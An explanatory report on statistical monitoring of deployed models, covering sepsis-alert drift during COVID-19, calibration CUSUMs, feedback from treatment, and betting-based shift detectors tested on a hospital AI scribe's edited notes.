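A monitor that sends a one-letter prompt every hour is poor at detecting faults that affect few requests. If a router misdirects 0.8% of requests at random, it will misdirect one of the monitor's prompts about once every five days, and one odd response out of 24 hardly changes the average. Sending prompts more often helps only if the fault can affect them. The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so no single prompt could have triggered it. An operator can write long test sessions with pauses and tool calls, but these cost far more, and someone has to anticipate which conditions might trigger a fault.

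Checking only the first token can also miss changes that appear later in an answer. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, and the first token might stay the same.

Replay covers more situations, but only those in the logs. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to the use of their data, so their replay would miss a fault that occurs only in those cases. Old conversations also contain no requests for features introduced with the new model.

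Fixed prompts are designed to exclude the effect of changes in what users ask, so they cannot detect misuse. If a gang starts using a model to write fraudulent emails, the model still answers a fixed prompt such as the letter "x" as it did before. Comparing a holdback with the rest of the users would not reveal the gang either, because its accounts would be split at random between the two groups. To find the gang, an operator has to study the changes in users that both methods filter out.

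## Hospital risk models during COVID-19

In spring 2020, the mix of patients in many American hospitals changed within a few weeks, while the software that predicted their risks stayed the same. This was a natural experiment in mix shift. Researchers could also eventually compare the predictions with what happened to the patients, which is rarely possible with a chatbot's answers.

### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

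Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The medical-records company Epic sells a model that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant to be the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the university's hospital raised an alert at a score of 6, and many others used 5 or 6.

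*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, using a threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day. It aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case.

| Week starting (days from first case) | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients flagged per day |
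|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From the week starting on day −21 to the week starting on day 21, the number of patients fell by 35% because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, but the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients flagged per day more than doubled. It rose at most of the larger hospitals, while the change varied among the smaller ones.

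The University of Michigan turned off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, called the alerts spurious and attributed them to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the patients it now scores. They believed the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

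Wong and colleagues were more cautious four months later. They thought the cancelled operations and the sicker patients who remained could explain the higher share. They had not measured whether the alerts were right. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the Michigan committee that switched the alerts off, co-wrote both papers.

The table shows that cancellations alone cannot explain the rise. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have been 14%, not 21%. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than before, or whom the model scored as if they were.

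### What an alarm on alert volume would have shown

The full data include eight weeks before the first case, with an average of 921 alerts a day and a standard deviation of 42 between weeks. A three-sigma chart based on those weeks would have had an upper limit of 1,047 alerts a day. The average for the week starting on day 14 was 1,042, just below the limit, so the alarm would have come a week later, at about the time Michigan's nurses had lost patience with the alerts.

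A chart of the share of patients flagged would have raised an alarm two weeks earlier, in the week starting on day 7, when the share reached 10.6% and passed the chart's limit of 10.3%. But the number of alerts that week was normal, and the share had risen only because the number of patients in the hospitals was falling.

These limits are rough, since eight weeks is a short baseline and a single hospital's counts vary more than the total for 24 hospitals. Still, a volume alarm would have been useful to a hospital worried about overworked nurses, who have to respond even to false alerts.

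The alert volume alone could not have shown whether the model had become less accurate. Suppose that 15% of the alerts, or 143 a day, were correct before the pandemic. If sepsis had become more common in proportion to the alerts, 204 of the 1,363 later alerts would have been correct, and the model would have been as reliable as before. If the number of correct alerts had stayed at 143, only 10% of the same 1,363 alerts would have been correct.

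### Calibration

To tell these cases apart, a hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes. A model is calibrated if, among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% have the predicted outcome, and likewise for every other level of risk:

Pr(outcome | predicted risk = q) = q.

A risk model can stay calibrated through a large change in the patient mix. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 2% risk for elective patients and a 10% risk for emergency patients. If the elective patients stay at home, the average risk in the hospital rises, and so does the number of alerts per patient, but 10% of the emergency patients still fall ill, as predicted. The risk-adjusted charts for surgeons also compare outcomes with predicted risks, but the hospital uses them to monitor the surgeon and assumes the risk model is right, whereas here it is checking the model itself.

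Calibration fails when new patients have a different risk from earlier patients with the same score. Suppose 100 ordinary patients with a score of 10 have a 10% risk of bacterial sepsis. They are joined by 100 COVID-19 patients whose fevers also give them a score of 10, but whose risk is only 3%. The observed sepsis rate among patients with this score drops to 6.5%. The hospital would want an alarm even though the model has not changed, because a score of 10 now corresponds to a lower risk. The null hypothesis is therefore that each score still corresponds to the same risk, not that the software is unchanged.

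A model can lose its calibration and still rank patients correctly. Guan and colleagues describe a study of models for acute kidney injury over nine years, in which the ranking stayed about as good as before while the predicted probabilities drifted from the real rates. A monitor that tracked only the AUC, which depends on ranking, would not have detected the drift.

### The score-based CUSUM

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, developed a score-based CUSUM for calibration. Here "score" is a statistical term for the direction in which a new observation would push the estimated parameters, not a patient's risk score.

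1. Collect predictions and outcomes from a period in which the model is presumed to work normally, and estimate how the probability of the outcome depends on the prediction.
2. For each new patient i, compute the expected probability p_i, using only data from earlier patients.
3. When the outcome y_i is known (1 if it happened, 0 if not), compute the score (y_i − p_i) × z_i, where z_i holds the quantities in the calibration model, for example the number 1 and the prediction.
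4. Add up the scores from every possible starting patient s to the present patient t, and keep the sum that is furthest from zero:

C(t) = max over s of ‖Σ_{i=s..t} (y_i − p_i) × z_i‖,

where the double bars mean adding up the absolute values of the components.

5. Raise an alarm if C(t) exceeds a limit h(t), which the procedure recomputes for every patient.

Suppose four patients have expected probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and only the second and third fall ill. If z is the number 1, their scores are −0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and −0.4. After the third patient, the scores sum to 1.4 starting from the first patient, 1.5 from the second and 0.8 from the third, so C is 1.5. After the fourth patient, C falls to 1.1. Including the prediction in z lets the monitor detect when high-risk patients do worse and low-risk patients do better, even if the total number of illnesses stays as expected.

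Feng and colleagues' procedure sets the limit by simulating outcomes as if nothing had changed, much like Zhang and Woodall's method for monitoring surgeons. That method took the predicted risks as correct, whereas Feng and colleagues' limits allow for error in the estimated baseline. They also fix the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period instead of the average run length. In simulations, false alarms were still too frequent when the baseline was small.

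The procedure updates its estimate of normal calibration as patients arrive, so, like any moving baseline, it could miss a very slow decline. However, the estimate should shift more slowly than a four-week average because it uses all past patients.

### A nausea model in the pandemic

Feng and colleagues tried the method on past records from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery from age, sex, smoking, blood tests and a standard rating of the patient's health. They then locked the model, making no further changes to it. They used 200 patients as a baseline and monitored the model from mid-December 2019. They set the limits to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm.

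The monitor's chart began to climb in May, but the monitor did not raise an alarm until late 2020, a delay of around half a year in a hospital where the patients had changed abruptly. Feng and colleagues list three possible causes: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, different kinds of patients were having surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' general health. The chart cannot show which of these was responsible. Because the monitor had a one-in-five chance of a false alarm, the alarm alone is only moderate evidence of a real change, although its timing makes one plausible.

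In a second trial, the researchers retrained the model after every ten patients. They used 40% of the data for retraining and 60% for monitoring, because a model cannot be tested fairly on outcomes it has learned from. The monitor detected no change in calibration. The model's AUC, which had dropped to 0.59 at the beginning of the pandemic, recovered to 0.63.

This comparison is less direct than it seems. Splitting the data slowed the collection of a baseline, so monitoring of the retrained model began only in October 2020, and its baseline already included the first months of the pandemic. The monitor also had fewer patients from which to detect a fault. An AUC of 0.63 is not much better than guessing, and good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that predicted the average risk for everyone would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't identify which patients were at higher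 risk.

Simulations support the idea that retraining helps, at least for small changes. When Feng and colleagues weakened the relationship between patients' characteristics and their outcomes by half, a retrained model often recovered before the monitor had enough data for an alarm, and the monitor raised one in fewer than half the runs. When they weakened it by 80%, retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients but didn't prevent it, and the model was still wrong during the delay.

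### When treatment makes a good model look wrong

Doctors treat patients whom a model flags, and successful treatment prevents the predicted outcome. The prediction then looks like a mistake. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives this as one possible reason hospitals use so few of the many accurate models for intensive care.

Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 100 of the flagged patients and 40 of the others would fall ill. Doctors treat every flagged patient, which prevents 60 of the 100 illnesses.

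| | Ill among 200 flagged | Ill among 800 others | Flagged patients who fall ill | Ill patients whom the model had flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra treatment | 100 | 40 | 50% | 71% |
| With treatment | 40 | 40 | 20% | 50% |

The model is equally good in the first and second rows. An engineer who saw only the second row might adjust the model to predict lower risks, and then doctors would treat fewer patients and more would fall ill. An AI provider that suspends accounts with a high predicted risk of fraud has the same difficulty, because a suspended account can't be used for the fraud that would have confirmed the prediction.

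Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose to add the prevented illnesses back in. They estimate how much the model has changed the overall illness rate:

effect of model = (E × T) after deployment − (E × T) before deployment,

where T is the share of patients treated and E is the average effect of treatment on the risk of those patients. In the example, treatment lowers the risk of flagged patients from 50% to 20%, so E is −30 percentage points. T rises from zero to 20%, which makes the effect of the model −6 points. Dividing this by the share flagged and subtracting it from the observed 20% gives 20% + 6%/0.2 = 50%, the correct figure.

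The correction depends on an accurate estimate of E. If the hospital believed that treatment lowers the risk by 20 points instead of 30, it would calculate 40% instead of 50% and conclude that a stable model had deteriorated. Estimating E requires data on everything that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and nobody can tell from the data whether something is missing. The correction worked well in simulations by Ansari and colleagues, but the method covers only yes-or-no outcomes, one prediction per patient, and models that influence doctors through alerts alone.

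### Monitoring the untreated

The score-based CUSUM uses only patients who received no extra treatment, so it does not need to estimate the treatment's effect. In the nausea study, this excluded anyone who got two or more anti-nausea drugs. Untreated patients usually have lower predicted risks than treated ones, which would make their overall illness rate misleading, so the monitor compares outcomes at each level of predicted risk. Feng and colleagues show that this is valid if either of two conditions holds and the data for retraining and monitoring are kept separate.

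One assumption is conditional exchangeability. Among patients with the same prediction and the same values of any other recorded factors the monitor adjusts for, the decision to treat must be unrelated to what would happen without treatment. This fails if doctors act on something the records omit, such as how unwell a patient looks.

The other condition is weaker. It allows doctors to use such unrecorded knowledge, as long as this distorts the data by a constant amount. Suppose 20% of all patients with a certain score would fall ill without treatment, but doctors pick out and treat some of the worst cases, so the rate among the untreated is 15%. If the rates rise to 30% and 25%, the monitor detects the full ten-point increase. If the first rate rises to 30% but doctors also get better at spotting the worst cases, so that the rate among the untreated stays at 15%, the monitor detects no change.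 Patients' risk and doctors' skill at spotting the worst cases could easily change together in a pandemic, as the patients change and doctors learn about a new disease.

Even when one of these conditions holds, the monitor needs data on untreated patients at the risk levels where the model has failed. In the example above, doctors treated all 200 flagged patients, so the monitor would have had no data on them. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, the doctors' trust in the model substantially delayed the alarm.

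A hospital could restore the missing data by withholding predictions from some patients at random, much as an AI operator keeps some users on an old model. Ansari and colleagues object that this may put patients at risk once doctors rely on the predictions.

Randomly assigning treatment does not always speed up detection either. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, where doctors can arrange a follow-up appointment. Randomising the appointments helped to detect a change among patients who had an appointment, but slowed detection among those who did not, because there were fewer of them. A naive monitor that ignored treatment was the fastest when the model deteriorated for everyone, partly because the model had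 already seemed to get worse on the day it was deployed. In some other cases it was among the slowest.

Doctors' actions can also affect a risk model's predictions. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Epic's model did no better than chance when it had only data from before patients with sepsis received treatments or tests. Much of its apparent accuracy may therefore have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. If doctors order more tests during a pandemic, such a model could produce higher scores for patients who are no sicker.

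### Late and missing outcomes

The score-based CUSUM assumes that each outcome is known immediately. This is nearly true of a six-hour sepsis prediction, but a 30-day readmission prediction takes a month to check. A hospital that discharges 50 patients a day would make 1,500 predictions with a faulty model before it had the complete outcome for the first patient, and the CUSUM's detection delay would be added to that month.

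Using incomplete outcomes makes the readmission rate appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose 15% of patients are readmitted within 30 days of discharge, spread evenly over that period. After ten days, 5% have been readmitted, so a monitor that counts everyone else as a success would show a two-thirds fall in readmissions. If it counted only patients whose outcome was already certain, it would show a rate of 100%, because no one can be certain to have avoided readmission until day 30. The simplest remedy is to wait 30 days for every patient. Comparing the ten-day readmission rate with its usual level is faster, but could miss a change that affects only later readmissions.

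Some outcomes never reach the records or cost too much to determine. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) discuss substitutes such as billing codes, laboratory results and 30-day outcomes in place of 90-day ones. They also suggest choosing which patients' outcomes to verify in order to learn as much as possible from a limited number of checks.

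Substitutes can also drift. Finlayson and colleagues note that when insurers paid differently for sepsis than for other causes of death, recorded sepsis diagnoses rose measurably. A calibration monitor that used those diagnoses could raise an alarm even though neither the model nor the patients had changed.

### Proposals since 2025

Dolin and colleagues want monitoring with explicit limits on false alarms and missed changes to become standard for medical AI. They cite a review that found a plan for surveillance after deployment in only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. In their scheme, a hospital first tests whether its data have changed and then tests separately whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount τ:

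null hypothesis: performance before − performance now ≤ τ.

In a large hospital system, almost any change in the patients will be statistically significant, so the tolerance lets the hospital ignore changes that are real but harmless. Dolin and colleagues prefer such tests to continual retraining and Bayesian methods. Continual retraining needs frequent outcomes and leaves auditors with a model that keeps changing, while Bayesian methods need reliable prior assumptions.

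A statistically valid test can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the model. In the example with 1,000 patients, such a test would correctly find that the share of flagged patients who fall ill had dropped from 50% to 20%, and a hospital might then withdraw a model that was preventing illness. Dolin and colleagues leave such causal questions to future work. Their proposal also excludes language models, whose varying answers and changing prompts they regard as a further problem.

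Other proposals differ mainly in what hospitals would report. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) recommends treating calibration error over time as a main measure of clinical risk, and reporting how long each period of drift lasted and how severe it was. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) wants hospitals to track whether patients benefit. Patient benefit matters most, but it is a poor test of the model alone. Ansari and colleagues point out that outcomes also depend on whether doctors act on the predictions, whether they have an effective treatment, and the season.

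Few hospitals do much of this monitoring yet. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) reports that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that re-evaluation is rarely funded and even more rarely required. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring.

Critics of a general requirement think it would waste effort. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) would limit extra surveillance to devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm, and leave the rest to existing safety procedures. It proposes periodic revalidation for some devices, with less frequent tests for those that prove stable.

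Lengthening the intervals between tests is a sensible way to save effort on harmless tools, but it relies on past stability to predict future stability. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found only minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. Because of that record, such a schedule might have given the model a long interval just before the pandemic. A hospital could reduce this risk by ordering an extra test whenever its patient mix changes sharply. In March 2020, a simple chart of the number of patients in the hospital would have been enough to trigger one.

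## Monitoring an AI scribe's notes at a hospital

An AI scribe listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note, which the doctor edits and signs. Because the draft is text rather than a predicted risk, the hospital can't check it against a later outcome. The closest substitute is a record of what the doctors changed.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used such records to test a new kind of monitor at the University of California, San Francisco. On February 25, 2026, the vendor of the hospital's scribe updated the model to improve its notes in rheumatology, which treats joint diseases. It disclosed no details beyond the date. The researchers collected 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. From each note they took the section on the patient's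 current illness and listed the words the clinician deleted, inserted or replaced, with three words of context around each edit.

Deciding in advance what to count in such data is hard. A count of corrected drug names would miss a change in the order of the paragraphs, much as OpenAI's measures missed sycophancy. A general measure, such as how unusual each note is, covers more kinds of change but reacts weakly to any one of them. The new monitor therefore chooses its measure while it runs. Normally this would cause constant false alarms, because a program that searches thousands of features will always find one that seems to have changed. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by making the program bet on each feature before it processes the next note.

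### A bet on the next note

Suppose that clinicians used to correct a diagnosis in 40% of notes. A program called the bettor predicts that these corrections have become more common, and stakes imaginary money on the next note. Its rate of return is

r_t = f_t(X_t) − baseline average of f_t,

where X_t is note number t and f_t is the chosen feature, here 1 if the note contains such a correction and 0 if not. The return is 0.6 with a correction and −0.4 without one. If nothing has changed, the average return is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0, so the bet is fair.

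The bettor stakes only a fraction λ_t of its money, which keeps it from going bankrupt. With λ_t = 0.5, a corrected note multiplies its money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3, and an uncorrected note multiplies it by 0.8.

A bettor with a single dollar would be in poor shape when a change finally came. The bet is fair on average, but the average includes a few very lucky runs, and in a typical run the money shrinks by about 3% a note. After 100 uneventful notes, only about six cents would be left. The monitor therefore adds a new dollar before every note. If M_t is the total after note t, then

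M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) × (1 + λ_t × r_t), with M_0 = 0.

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion, which statisticians have used to detect changes since the 1960s. The monitor raises an alarm when M_t reaches 1/α, for example 300 if α is 1/300. The first five notes might go as follows.

| Note | Diagnosis corrected? | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | (1 + 0) × 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Yes | (1 + 0.80) × 1.3 | 2.34 |
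| 3 | Yes | (1 + 2.34) × 1.3 | 4.34 |
| 4 | No | (1 + 4.34) × 0.8 | 4.27 |
| 5 | Yes | (1 + 4.27) × 1.3 | 6.86 |

The bettor has turned $5 into $6.86, which is ordinary luck. If corrections had risen to 60% of notes, the bettor's money would grow by 10% per note on average and take roughly 40 notes to reach $300.

The CUSUM version of the game counts only the money from the most profitable starting date, whereas the Shiryaev–Roberts version adds up the money from all of them. The sum therefore reaches the same limit sooner. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) recommends the sum when normal data vary too much for anyone to calculate a lower limit that CUSUM could use.

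### Why the bettor may learn

The guarantee against false alarms has a very short proof. While nothing has changed, betting adds nothing to the money on average, so the expected total when the alarm comes equals the expected number of dollars paid in. The monitor pays in one dollar per note, and the total at the alarm is at least 1/α. Therefore

average run length ≥ 1/α.

Shin and colleagues define an e-detector as a monitor whose expected value when it stops is at most the expected number of observations up to that point. Setting the limit requires no simulation and does not assume that the data follow a bell curve. At this department's earlier rate of five notes a day, a limit of 300 means at most one false alarm every two months on average.

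The proof requires each bet to be fair given everything that came before it, but the bettor can pick the feature in any way. It can study all the earlier notes, drop a feature that has lost money and try another. Switching features, however often, gives it no advantage, just as a gambler at a fair roulette wheel gains none by changing systems.

However, the bettor must choose a feature before it sees the note. If it looked first, it could always pick a feature that the note contains and that only 40% of notes normally have. Its money would grow by 30% every time, and the total would pass 300 at the seventeenth note even if nothing had changed.

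The size of the stake affects how small a change the monitor can detect, but not the guarantee. If corrections rise only from 40% to 45%, a bettor that stakes half its money still loses about 0.5% per note in a typical run, while one that stakes a fifth gains about 0.5%. Zhou and colleagues used one half throughout and left the search for better stakes to later work.

### Thirty notes in place of the true baseline

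To make the bets exactly fair, the hospital would need to know the true baseline rate of every feature the bettor might choose. Zhou and colleagues instead set aside m notes from before monitoring, called the calibration set, and use the feature's average among them:

r_t = f_t(X_t) − (1/m) × Σ_i f_t(Z_i),

where Z_1 to Z_m are the calibration notes. The bettor may not use these notes to choose its features. If it could, it would favour features that were rare among them by chance, and would then profit when later notes returned to the usual rate.

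Because the bets are now only approximately fair, the average run length is guaranteed to be at least 1/α only in the limit as m grows, provided that the features come from a family that is not too complex and some other technical conditions hold. The theorem does not specify how large m must be. In simulations with 2,000 unchanging streams per setting, the average run length fell short of its target mainly when there were 10 calibration notes and the target was 10,000 observations. Thirty notes were enough, and the researchers used 30 in all their experiments.

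However, these are averages over many calibration sets, and a hospital has only one. Suppose the bettor always bets on the same feature, whose true rate is 40%. In a set of 30 notes, the feature will often appear in 9 or 15 notes instead of the expected 12.

| Calibration notes with the feature | Average growth per note | Expected total after 56 notes with no change |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 30 | +5% | 302 |
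| 12 of 30 | 0% | 56 |
| 15 of 30 | −5% | 18 |

The first hospital would soon get a false alarm, while the third might wait years for one. That long wait raises the average run length across hospitals but doesn't delay the first hospital's false alarm. A bettor that keeps changing its feature is less affected by baseline errors, because the errors for different features partly cancel. With 30 notes and a limit of 300, the simulated false alarms came at about the same times as with exact baselines.

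*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) offers a stricter guarantee. It limits the chance of a false alarm for the particular calibration set a hospital has, except for a small, chosen proportion of unlucky sets. But its method monitors a score fixed in advance, so it cannot learn what to measure.

### How the bettors choose

Zhou and colleagues compared several bettors. One represents each note as an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. Before each bet, the bettor splits the past notes into an earlier and a later group with different average embeddings, using the same method that dated the change in the Claude Code logs to mid-February. The bettor then trains a simple classifier to tell the later group from the earlier one. If the classifier gives the next note a score of 0.7 and the calibration notes average 0.5,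 the return is 0.2.

Another bettor looks for features that people can understand, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini:

1. The language model lists key phrases for each past note.
2. A clustering program groups the phrases into 25 topics and finds those whose frequency has changed most.
3. The language model turns these topics into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the clinician removed redundant text.
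4. The language model answers the questions for every note, and the bettor keeps up to four that best separate earlier notes from later ones.

An ensemble averages the totals M_t of these two bettors. Shin and colleagues show that an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so combining them does not weaken the guarantee. If only one bettor detects the change, the ensemble is a little slower than that bettor alone. The bettor's total has to reach about 600 to bring the average to 300, which takes about ten more notes when the total typically grows by 7% a note.

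The comparison also included fixed monitors. Some measured how far an observation was from a typical one. Others used a direction the researchers had described in words, such as the difference between "a photo of a bird" and "a photo of a bird with a yellow bill".

### Reviews, birds and clinical notes

In the first two experiments, the researchers created the change themselves by mixing in more reviews or photographs with a chosen attribute.

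| Data | Change | Fastest learning monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | Language-model questions, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then language-model questions |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then language-model questions |
| Scribe notes | Vendor's model update | Ensemble and embeddings |

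For the reviews, the language model soon proposed checking whether a review mentioned the restaurant's ambiance or atmosphere. Its bettor then detected the change only slightly more slowly than a monitor that used the true difference between the two sets of reviews. A fixed monitor built from a written description of the same change was slow, apparently because the description did not translate well into embeddings. Knowing what will change is not enough to build a good fixed monitor. For the white crowns, the language model sometimes proposed checking for dark heads instead, which works equally well because the bettor can bet on a feature becoming rarer.

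On the scribe notes, every learning monitor detected the change much faster than every fixed one. Embeddings worked better here than yes-or-no questions, probably because the update had altered the whole structure of the drafts and a few questions captured only part of that. The fixed monitors were at a slight disadvantage because they used half of the 30 calibration notes to define their score, which left only the other half for comparison.

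The hospital rankings are less certain than those for the reviews and birds. Each run drew 150 later notes from a pool of only 190, so repeated runs largely reused the same notes. The bettors placed no bets on the first 75 notes, which they used for learning. With 30 more for calibration, a department that produces five notes a day would wait three weeks before monitoring began. The language-model questions cost a median of $13.59 per run.

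### What the hospital's staff could use

The team that runs the hospital's AI systems preferred the questions to the embeddings, even though the questions were slower, because they pointed to possible improvements and unexpected effects of the update. Here are some of the questions the bettor had chosen by the end of its runs, with the share of notes for which the answer was yes.

| Question | Before update | After update |
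|---|---|---|
| Does the draft include unneeded non-clinical material, such as introductory sentences? | 93% | 60% |
| Does the edit restructure the note and remove introductory sentences or sections? | 85% | 61% |
| Does the edit correct or improve diagnostic information? | 38% | 59% |
| Does the draft omit or misstate details of drugs, treatment or procedures? | 59% | 43% |
| Does the edit correct errors such as drug orders, clinicians' names or treatment details? | 54% | 74% |

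Of the 72 questions from 18 runs, 46 were about unneeded content, and the average share of yes answers to these fell from 79% to 60%. This fits the rheumatologists' reports that the new drafts were better organised and contained less irrelevant material. Clinicians would also plausibly edit unneeded content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, a separate study of 200 notes, found that they often restructured and condensed the drafts.

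The evidence about medical accuracy is mixed. Rheumatologists reported more precise information about drugs, and the results for the fourth question support this, but the results for the fifth suggest that accuracy fell. Both questions combine several kinds of error, so the rise in the fifth could have come from errors in clinicians' names. Someone would have to read the notes to find out.

Even the clearest result has two possible explanations. The scribe may have written fewer introductions, or clinicians may have begun to trust it and stopped deleting them. Zhou and colleagues list such overreliance among the possible causes of a change. Either explanation would mean fewer deletions, and the language model was given only the edits and a few words around them, so it had to infer from these what the draft contained. Monitoring the full drafts before clinicians edit them would remove this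 ambiguity.

The language model that answers the questions must also stay the same. If its provider replaced it halfway through, the bettor could profit from the new model's different answers. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a separate betting test of the grading model on a stream of "anchor" items. It compares this test with the common practice of repeating a significance test after every observation without correcting for the repetition. On two datasets, that practice raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

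### When the patients or clinicians change

The monitor's null hypothesis is that all notes are independent and come from the same distribution. A change in the patients violates this hypothesis, just as a change in the scribe does. If the monitor raises an alarm because a new kind of patient has arrived, it correctly rejects the null hypothesis, but a hospital that wants to check its scribe would consider this a false alarm.

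The two periods in the study ran from late December to late April, so the study roughly compared winter with early spring. Joint diseases vary with the season. *Influence of seasonal changes on disease activity and distribution of affected joints* (Mori, Sawada and colleagues, 2019) examined records of 12,839 people with rheumatoid arthritis in Japan and found the disease most active in spring and least active in autumn. Patients seen in spring had 1.8 swollen joints on average, compared with 1.3 in winter. *Gout flares, serum urate and seasonality* (Finnikin, Mallen and Roddy, 2026) found that flares among British patients were 1.46 times as frequent in July as in December. It also cites American research that found a peak in spring.

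More cases of gout and swollen joints are unlikely to explain why clinicians deleted fewer introductory sentences. But they could have led the embedding bettor to detect a change sooner, because it can bet on any difference in the text, including new symptoms and drugs.

The mix of clinicians may also have changed. Some probably edit drafts more heavily than others, and if one heavy editor in a small department goes on leave, the edits become lighter on average even though the scribe hasn't changed. The fall from 300 notes to 190 is a reason to check which clinicians the notes came from.

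Clinicians' schedules also undermine the assumption that notes are independent. When a heavy editor writes ten notes in a row, a bettor that has seen the first five can predict that the sixth will probably be heavily edited too. The bet is then no longer fair, so the bettor can make money without any lasting change.

The experiment could not measure how often events such as a busy week or a doctor's absence would cause alarms, because the researchers built each test stream by drawing notes from the two pools instead of keeping them in date order. This spread the effects of those events over the whole period and put the entire difference between winter and spring at the date of the update. The researchers checked for false alarms on unchanging streams of reviews and birds, but not on clinical notes. Running the monitor in date order over the same months of a year without an update would show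 how many alarms the season causes.

### Separating the scribe from its users

Zhou and colleagues partly address this by letting the hospital instruct the language model to look only for changes of practical interest, such as in the quality of the notes, and ignore others, such as in writing style. After an alarm, staff can read the questions and dismiss, for example, one about a rise in gout. The researchers warn that a question may describe something that accompanies the real cause, so an expert still has to interpret it. An earlier monitor called WATCH allows null hypotheses that adapt to expected changes, but Zhou and colleagues do not address these.

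A hospital could also compare each note with calibration notes for the same diagnosis. Suppose clinicians correct the diagnosis in 60% of gout notes and 35% of others. If 20% of patients have gout, the overall correction rate is 40%. If gout patients increase to 40%, the rate rises to 45%, and a bettor that stakes half its money gains an average of 2.5% per note even though the scribe has not changed. With separate baselines for gout and other diseases, the average gain returns to zero. But a calibration set of 30 notes would contain only about six for gout, so the hospital would need a larger set. Separate baselines also don't correct for changes in severity within a diagnosis, such as the extra swollen joints in spring.

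*Testing for concept shift online* (2020) provides a betting test of this general kind. The test splits the evidence of change in a stream into two parts, one for changes in the labels and one for changes in the data that accompany each label. If the hospital used the diagnosis as the label, the second part would test whether notes for the same diagnosis had changed, even if the diagnoses varied irregularly.

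Another option is to tolerate limited change. The null hypothesis can allow the data to vary, as long as the bettor's money cannot grow on average under it. A hospital could therefore test the hypothesis that clinicians correct the diagnosis in at most 45% of notes, and subtract 0.45 instead of 0.40 from each observation. Seasonal variation between 38% and 44% would then lose the bettor money. If the rate rose to 60%, the bettor's money would grow by 7.5% a note instead of 10%, so the alarm would come somewhat later. Shin and colleagues used this kind of null hypothesis for a basketball team whose results varied from season to season. They looked for a lasting improvement and detected one in the season when LeBron James returned.

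*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence that a model's average error since monitoring began exceeds its original error by more than a tolerated amount. The method allows the incoming data to drift throughout. A long normal period can delay the alarm for a later fault. If the error rate is 40% for 900 notes and then rises to 60%, the average takes another 900 notes to reach 50%. The paper also describes starting a new test at every time point, which avoids this delay.

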